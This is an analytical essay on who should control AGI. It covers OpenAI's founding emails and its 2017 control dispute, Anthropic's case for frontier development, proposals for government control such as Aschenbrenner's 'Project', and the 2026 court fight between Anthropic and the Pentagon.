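Altman wanted to concentrate talent as the Manhattan Project had, but nobody had authority over his project as the government had over Groves and Oppenheimer. Its founders therefore had to decide for themselves who would control what they built. On 24 June Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation would use the technology "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

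In the same email, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had the power seemed safest to him. The group of five is hard to reconcile with that aim. Nobody had elected any of them, and Altman reserved the unclear cases for them, which would probably include the most important cases.

Musk's complaint in the emails was about concentration of power, and they contain little about whether Google was careless. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them.

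The argument also helped OpenAI recruit. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the New Yorker reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz describe how Altman cast OpenAI as the good guys of a new Manhattan Project, with Google or China in the place of the Nazis. Marantz says that Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. OpenAI was a nonprofit that could not outbid Google, so it needed to offer recruits something besides money. This doesn't show that the founders were insincere, but a belief that helps a company recruit deserves more checking than one that puts it at a disadvantage.

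### Openness as a remedy for concentrated power

OpenAI's founders first proposed that everyone should hold AGI. In his December 2015 draft of the company's founding announcement, Musk promised that it would spread AI technology "as broadly as possible" so that the technology's power would not be too concentrated. In his version, Altman called AI an extension of individual human wills. Greg Brockman, another founder, argued in March 2016 that this approach would keep people safe because, if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". He added that he did not claim to have all the answers.

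If this worked, it would be much less dangerous for any one developer to build AGI first. A developer that publishes everything gains no lasting power over anyone else, so the public would not have to trust it for long.

The founders privately gave up the strong form of the idea within weeks. On 2 January 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, citing a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever replied for OpenAI that the post was about a hard takeoff, in which AI improves very quickly. He said that if that happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI.

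Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

Sutskever's reasoning is sound if his two assumptions hold. But following it would leave people dependent on OpenAI to keep its promise to share the benefits, whereas openness was meant to give them the science to build their own AI. OpenAI would also be at its most secretive when its power was greatest.

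Openness also looked less useful as the founders changed their minds about what AI research needs. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, and that people with ideas mattered more than large computer clusters. By June 2017 he said that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI) to 5,000, and estimated that one of Google's research groups had about 100,000.

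When chips are scarce, the companies that already have them benefit most from published ideas. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk that an open laboratory unable to compete seriously with Google might be making things worse by helping it "for free", since Google could copy any advance and run it at scale. This was an argument for secrecy based on competition, whereas Sutskever had argued for secrecy on grounds of safety. A company that stops publishing can cite safety when it mostly wants to keep its lead, and outsiders will struggle to tell which motive is behind the decision.

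According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), AI leaders still disagree about whether it is safer to spread powerful AI or contain it, and they spent the summer of 2026 pressing rival plans for superintelligence on Washington.

### The fight over control in 2017

OpenAI needed money to buy chips. In July 2017, Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. OpenAI could not expect to raise anywhere near that much in donations. That summer, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become, or create, a for-profit company.

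On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman agreed completely and set out a path with three stages:

1. A nonprofit doing AI research, until the end of 2017.
2. A for-profit company doing AI research and hardware, from 2018.
3. A "government project". For the date he wrote "when: ??".

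One of the people most committed to building AGI in a private company expected the state to eventually join the effort or take it over. In the published part of the email, he did not explain how this would happen or which officials would be in charge.

On 11 August an OpenAI system beat the world's best players in a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and negotiations over the company began. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, sent Musk notes on what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They would let Musk have nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, whatever happened to the founders. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start a company.

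According to OpenAI, Musk demanded majority equity, initial control and the job of chief executive. Messages between Brockman and Zilis in early September put his share at 50 to 60%. OpenAI also recalls him saying on a call that he did not care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

Musk's email of 13 September is more moderate than OpenAI's summary of it. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". His investment round would carry the right to appoint four directors, and the ordinary shareholders would appoint three. The board would then grow to 12 members, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, Musk's four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited onto the board opposed them.

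Musk's rule for new directors weakened this promise. All but one of the existing directors would have had to agree to each addition. On the first board of seven, any two of his four appointees could therefore have blocked every new member, keeping the board small and his majority intact. Control would have changed quickly only if he allowed it, though he may not have intended this.

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much it mattered to him. He had insisted on being chief executive, a job he claimed to hate, so that everyone would know who was in charge.

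They also rejected Musk's assurance that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They wrote that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. By 1945, the Manhattan Project had likewise become much more important than any one of its scientists.

The two men then applied Musk's argument against Google to Musk himself. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They thought it unwise to choose a structure that would let Musk make himself a dictator, especially when they could design a different one. Their objection was to the structure, so it does not depend on Musk being a bad man and would apply equally to a company run by anyone else, including them.

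Their doubts about Altman were more personal. They praised him for counterbalancing Musk and for standing his ground on long-term control of AGI when they were ready to ignore the issue. But they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and wrote that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how it connected to his political goals. Sutskever's doubts lasted. WNYC Studios quotes him as saying, before the board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, that Altman should not be the one with "his finger on the button".

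Brockman and Sutskever also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions, which they said was why they had not pushed harder about control.

Musk answered nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that discussions were over. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google, and he proposed attaching it to Tesla, his car company. In his reply, Brockman resolved that they would try their best to remain a nonprofit, and that they would not destroy the world in a close race, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Musk left the board in February. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit.

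### The alleged plan to sell AGI to world powers

Brockman's "government project" may help explain a disputed episode later in 2017. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, an adviser hired by Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the leadership that the nonprofit could coordinate AI companies and eventually help bring about an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money, since OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, "so as not to destabilize the world order". Those powers include Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

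PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* recounts a harsher version from The New Yorker, in which the idea was to enrich OpenAI by playing world powers against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, described "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". A country that refused to pay would have to fear what the paying countries might get.

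Kevin Roose gave a third account in The Atlantic in September 2026, which 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises in Chinese. In Roose's account, Brockman and Sutskever had a motive other than money. They reportedly reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI out of private hands because of its importance to national security, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights early and use the money to build it. In a December 2017 email, Amodei objected that the plan would worsen an arms race, could lead to human-rights atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

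OpenAI called the New Yorker's description "ridiculous". It said that people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations, and that nobody took such a plan seriously. It told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

OpenAI's leaders probably did discuss something of the kind. Three news organisations reported it, the New Yorker reviewed documents from the time, and OpenAI admits to talks about an international arrangement. It is much less clear how far the idea got. Clark and Amodei now help run Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so they have an interest in making OpenAI look bad. The accounts also differ on why OpenAI dropped the idea. The New Yorker says employees talked of resigning, while The Atlantic says OpenAI shelved it when Microsoft invested.

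The idea is partly defensible, since giving AGI to several great powers at once might keep any one of them from dominating. But an auction would have meant selling what OpenAI had promised to hold for the world. OpenAI's leaders also seem to have considered it partly because they needed funds, and Brockman and Sutskever had blamed that same pressure in September for their own bad judgement.

### Anthropic's reasons for building frontier AI

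Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. The Journal reports that in his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that divided AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and works on AGI's dangers and opportunities. Amodei thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

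He kept the commercial quarter partly because the research is expensive. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that many safety methods can be tested only on large models, and that the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. A company that wants to study these problems therefore has to pay for frontier models. Anthropic also wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

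The other reason concerns who builds AGI first. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that it is building a technology it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. It calls this a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Altman made much the same bet in May 2015, when the developer he wanted to beat was Google.

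Amodei's essays differ from Altman's emails on who should lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. He likens the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. He also writes in the essay that it is dangerous to see companies as unilaterally shaping the world.

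In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that nobody can stop AI. He says the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, the autocracies would carry on. He thinks a modest slowdown is possible only if democracies deny autocracies chips for a few years and use the time gained to build AI more carefully.

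In the same essay Amodei lists those who might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He admits that including the last is awkward for the chief executive of an AI company. AI companies run the data centres, know best how to use the models and can influence enormous numbers of users, though they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can guard against this risk. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to do certain things, such as stockpiling military hardware or letting one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

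This is a better argument than the one in Altman's early emails, because it does not depend on the assumption that the company will stay good. But it shifts much of the required trust to democratic governments, which are second on Amodei's own list. It also does not settle what a company should do when its government wants something the company considers wrong, a problem Anthropic faced in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

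The essays argue that democracies should lead, but they don't show that Anthropic in particular should be one of the leading companies. OpenAI and Google are also American, so democracies would probably have led without Anthropic. The case for Anthropic's existence therefore depends on how much safer it is than those two companies and how it affects the rest of the industry.

### Every rival can make the same argument

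The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI feared that the wrong people would build AGI, and they responded by starting companies to build it themselves. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AGI. Amodei came to distrust OpenAI's leaders and founded Anthropic. Musk had distrusted them too, and he started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI.

If four companies each believe that they are the most trustworthy, at least three are wrong. This does not refute the argument, because one of them may be right. But a founder's confidence is weak evidence, because the other companies' founders are confident too. In the 2017 emails, even Brockman and Sutskever could not decide whether to trust Musk or Altman, though they knew both men well, had worked with them for almost two years and had every reason to judge them correctly. Governments and the public know far less about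 the people who run AI companies.

A company can show that by "a careful developer" it doesn't just mean itself by promising to help a careful rival. OpenAI did this in its 2018 charter, which said that if a safer AGI project emerged, OpenAI would stop competing with it and assist it. According to Roose, during the negotiations over Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, Amodei fought to make sure that Microsoft could not veto a future acquisition of OpenAI, since an acquisition was the most likely way to keep the promise. The promise is a good one, but OpenAI also judges whether a rival is safe enough, and a company that thinks itself the most careful will never see a reason to step aside.

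A trustworthy company can also become less careful by the time it builds AGI, which may be many years and many investors after its founders wrote down their intentions. Goldman (2026) notes that OpenAI removed explicit bans on military uses from its policies in 2024. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence and left for Anthropic that year, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Anthropic faces similar pressures. Five years after Amodei's memo about public-good companies, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and hoping to do so before OpenAI.

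The argument leaves open what the careful company should do after it wins the race. In October 2026, Altman told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) describes one in which a single company becomes powerful enough to shut out all rivals and "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman was not announcing a policy, but a company that took this path to keep AGI out of dangerous hands would have the absolute control that Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk about.

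### Entering the race or staying out

A new company cannot join the race without affecting it. Suppose that a newcomer has a chance *p* of building AGI first. The risk of catastrophe is *a* if it wins and *b* if someone else does, and one more competitor adds *d* to the risk whoever wins, because everyone has less time to be careful. Entering reduces the total risk only if

*p*(*b* − *a*) > *d*

If the newcomer has a 25% chance of winning and would halve a 20% risk, its entry lowers the expected risk by 2.5 percentage points. The company does more harm than good if its presence adds more than that to everyone's risk. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a company can be much safer than its rivals and still make matters worse by entering.

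The inequality also shows why careful companies race so hard. A company with little chance of winning does little good this way, so it has to raise *p*, which tends to raise *d* too. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI had to do "to be in the business of building safe AGI", including having the best AI results every year and locking down "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Musk's advice to overestimate competitors is sensible for one company, but when every company follows it, they all hurry to beat rivals who are further behind than they think.

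There is some reason to think that new entrants sped up AI development. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come more slowly without the rivalry between the two companies. This is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, not a measurement, but such intense competition seems unlikely to have slowed anyone down. d'Ancona's *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026) charges that Anthropic's trillion-dollar share offering and the breakneck pace of the technology are hastening the disaster the company claims to be averting.

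Defenders of Anthropic reply that *d* could be negative. A careful company at the frontier can show that safety measures are practical, and rivals may copy them to protect their reputations or because governments start to require them. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within a year. Those two companies might have done so anyway, and a published framework does not guarantee careful conduct, but Anthropic could not have set this example if it had stayed out of frontier AI development.

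Their other reply is that staying out leaves the field to less careful people. This is the hardest point to answer, because a researcher who refuses to build AGI does not stop others from building it. The chips, the investors and most of the other researchers remain, and companies make their decisions without one of the people most likely to object. Amodei could object to selling AGI in 2017 because he worked at OpenAI.

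The case for a trustworthy company joining the race to build AGI gets stronger with each company that has already joined. In 2015 DeepMind was well ahead, and a serious new competitor gave it a reason to hurry. By 2021 OpenAI and Google were already competing, so Anthropic's arrival probably changed the pace less than OpenAI's had. There was also a larger number of careless developers to worry about. Altman therefore had a weaker case for starting OpenAI than Amodei had for starting Anthropic, and OpenAI's entry strengthened Amodei's case.

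The reply also assumes that nobody can slow the race from outside, which Altman took almost for granted in 2015. OpenAI's leaders no longer treat the pace as something they must accept. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on the company's change of tone in September. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by the end of November, Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each increase. A company could accept such limits and still build AGI first. But if companies can agree on them and someone can enforce them, a careful person can reduce the danger without winning the race.

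## The case that the government should control AGI

Altman, Musk and Amodei each concluded that a company they trusted should build AGI first. Advocates of government control think no company should. They argue that if AGI is a weapon on the scale of the atomic bomb, it belongs with the armed forces. In a democracy, voters choose who commands the armed forces, but they can't elect or vote out the head of an AI company. Advocates also argue that only a state can protect such a weapon from foreign spies.

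The claim about legitimacy could be true even if the claim about security is false, since a government might have every right to hold AGI and still guard it badly. The claim about legitimacy also depends on AGI being mainly a weapon, because winning an election gives a government no special right to own the best software for ordinary work such as accounting.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a detailed case for government control in *IV. The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*. He thinks that letting a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Writing in 2024, he expected events to go roughly like this:

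1. By 2026 or 2027, AI progress frightens officials. The trigger might be a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies are inside the leading companies. Aschenbrenner compares the change of mood to March 2020, when the United States shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP.
2. The leading AI companies agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts in a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government. Congress votes trillions of dollars for chips and power.
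3. By 2027 or 2028, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, where they accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.
4. The United States brings in allies, including Britain for DeepMind and Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips. Aschenbrenner's model is the wartime Quebec Agreement between Britain and the United States.
5. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, with officials deciding when to slow down for safety. Superintelligence arrives by 2030.
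6. The government uses it first for defence, and to stop hostile states and terrorists from building their own. It offers the peaceful benefits to countries that give up their own projects.
7. Once the danger has passed, private companies develop the civilian uses.

The government could control AGI without owning the companies that build it. Aschenbrenner suggests that they might have the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He admits that this would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one. He also wants the Senate to confirm the key officials, whereas Roosevelt hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress.

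Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is about who would command AGI. He writes that the US military could already seize power, but that laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent it, and that these institutions have lasted for hundreds of years. By contrast, he writes, the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023.

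This is a good reason to prefer a president to a chief executive. But the checks on American nuclear weapons are weaker than Aschenbrenner implies, because the president has sole authority over their use. If the Project copied that arrangement, one person would command superintelligence. Generals can check a president by refusing orders only while the government needs them, and AI might take over their work.

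Aschenbrenner argues that no private company can withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence to steal its models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long investigation, finds that the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. It also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project even though the army ran it. An AGI project would need much better security, because a stolen model could be used much sooner than the stolen bomb secrets, which still left the Soviet Union to build its own reactors and plants.

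Aschenbrenner argues that competing companies cannot pause for safety without risking their position, while a single project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead to be more cautious. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. But merging the American companies would end only the race among them. If China were close behind, the officials in charge would face the same pressure to hurry that the companies face now. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would handle this competently, and recommends it only because he thinks the alternative is worse.

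Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction that the government will take charge whether or not anyone thinks it should. By early December 2026 the government had not merged the companies or moved their researchers, though his dates leave more time for that. He expected officials to draw the companies in, but the government's most forceful intervention that year was an attempt to expel one of the leading companies from government work.

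*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner's prediction could help bring itself about, because describing AI as a matter of national survival makes governments more likely to treat it that way, and so to race. Some evidence suggests that the essays had influence. They came out in June 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its recommendation that November, and *America's Superintelligence Project* credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream. But it also reports that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing such a project for years. Military planners would probably have taken an interest in AI even without the essays.

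### Degrees of government control

"Government control" can mean several arrangements:

- The government can buy AI as one customer among many. It can take its business elsewhere, but the company decides what to sell and on what terms.
- It can license AI. Companies own and run their models but need permission to train or release them, so officials can forbid things without directing the work.
- It can requisition AI by compelling a company to supply it. The usual instrument would be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers.
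- It can form a partnership, in which it pays for a joint project and sets the goals while companies supply the researchers and much of the equipment.
- It can nationalise AI by taking ownership of the models or the companies, as it owned the atomic bombs.

Control generally increases down the list, though an unwilling company might find requisition harsher than partnership.

Most American proposals that invoke the Manhattan Project would give the government much less control over AGI than it had over the bomb. The commission's 2024 recommendation falls between buying and partnership. The government would offer companies multiyear contracts and priority for supplies to reach AGI, but would not take them over. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025 to urge speed, but did not propose changing who owns AI. The Genesis Mission of November 2025 gives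 the government no authority over the companies' most capable models.

Altman said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He had wondered more than once whether the government might nationalise AI companies, and said he did not know what would happen. Brockman's 2017 plan had also included an eventual "government project". Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, was advising other companies on how to avoid nationalisation when he warned that it would follow if Silicon Valley threatened white-collar jobs and also let down the military.

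The left usually argues for nationalisation on the basis of jobs and profits rather than weapons. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half the stock of the major AI companies and put it in a sovereign wealth fund for the American people. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) supports going further. It argues that if executives are right that their products will devastate people's livelihoods, they can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair.

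In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) write that the founders of both companies said they could be trusted to develop AI for humanity, but that the companies protected their investors instead. They want the government to step in if the companies fail commercially. Under their plan, a company that succeeded in building AGI might therefore stay private, even though people worried about power would most want to control that company.

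Owning a company's shares is also different from commanding its AI. An analyst quoted in *What AI nationalization could really look like* sees a case for "nationalizing part of the upside" through a wealth fund, but does not endorse voting shares or government seats on company boards. Such a fund would spread the profits and leave the companies' managers in charge. A government could also take command of a model by requisition without owning any shares.

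Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that public ownership would leave the main problem in place. It argues that AI is designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a state that owned it would have the same product and the same reasons to use it. This is too sweeping a claim about all AI, but it's a fair warning that a government may want the same things from AI as private owners do.

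### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and a leading AI company fought openly over who sets the terms for military AI. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California laid out the facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

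In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

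Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the government's partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin pointed out, the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

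Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei said the company understood that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country", not an "out-of-control" AI company. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

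Meanwhile, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied on its own "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his employees. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless backed Anthropic in court, as did former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

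Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael called Anthropic a "hostile" party that might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had used two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

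On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The relevant law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down Claude once the department had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the only complaint specific to Anthropic was that officials did not trust the company. She concluded that they had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also ruled that the department could still choose another supplier.

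The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the military would need new versions. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

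Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings stand for now. Lin's order blocks federal agencies from carrying out Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the narrower designation. The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.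 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the government kept working with Anthropic, which it had called a threat. According to news reports that Lin cited, by April the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, the company's new model with strong hacking abilities.

### Whether a company may set terms for the armed forces

Torenberg commented on this dispute with the story of the McBombalds Corporation. Aschenbrenner had made the same point in 2024 when he asked readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. Both suggest that if Truman could not have accepted a supplier's conditions on the atomic bomb, a president cannot accept them on AI of comparable power.

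Others reached the same conclusion without comparing AGI to the bomb. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

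The Pentagon also had a practical worry, that an officer in the middle of an operation could not rely on a supplier to answer the phone. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its terms of use. The company's limits on the military were purely contractual, though such limits can still constrain an officer who takes contracts seriously.

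Anthropic's defenders can reply that refusing to sell something isn't a veto if the buyer can get it elsewhere. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI made a deal with him at once. This is a good answer while several companies have models of similar quality, but it would be a poor one if a single company had AGI and its rivals were years behind, because that company's refusal would then decide what the military could do. So anyone who thinks the first company to build AGI will have a long lead should worry much more about Anthropic's position than someone who expects the companies to stay close.

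The Pentagon and Amodei also disagree about the word "lawful". The Pentagon would leave the limits to the law, which elected representatives write. Amodei thinks the law on surveillance has not caught up with AI. Congress could settle this by passing its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind every supplier and have more legitimacy than a company's terms of service. Until it does, either the company or the Pentagon has to decide about uses the law does not yet address.

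The nuclear comparison also supports far more control than the government wanted. If Claude were like the bomb, the government would own it and no bank or law firm could buy it. Hegseth's order would have removed Claude from the US military but left it on sale to most of the world. That is a harsh but ordinary way to treat a supplier, and it would be strange for a weapon of mass destruction. The comparison may well suit some future system, but the dispute was over a commercial product that the Pentagon could replace.

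The dispute also showed that the government, as a customer, could not make Anthropic change its terms, even by threatening losses that the company put at billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Hegseth had raised the possibility of requisition but chose to exclude the company instead, which gave the Pentagon no more control over Claude than before. Someone who believes that the state must command AGI can reasonably conclude that buying access to it is not enough.

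### Objections to government control

A government that controlled AGI would also have an army, a police force and the power to tax and imprison. Critics of government control fear this combination more than a powerful company, and the Anthropic case gives them evidence. Lin found that officials tried to cripple the company because it criticised them in the press, and officials who would do that might use AGI against other critics.

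Defenders can answer that the courts did their job, since Lin suspended the measures before her within about a month. But in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtained AI in wartime. Judges often defer to the government when it invokes national security, and officials would run all of Aschenbrenner's Project as a national security matter. The Project's internal rules would therefore matter more than the chance of a lawsuit. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats a project under direct US government control as a possible future and proposes seven safety features to make it less dangerous.

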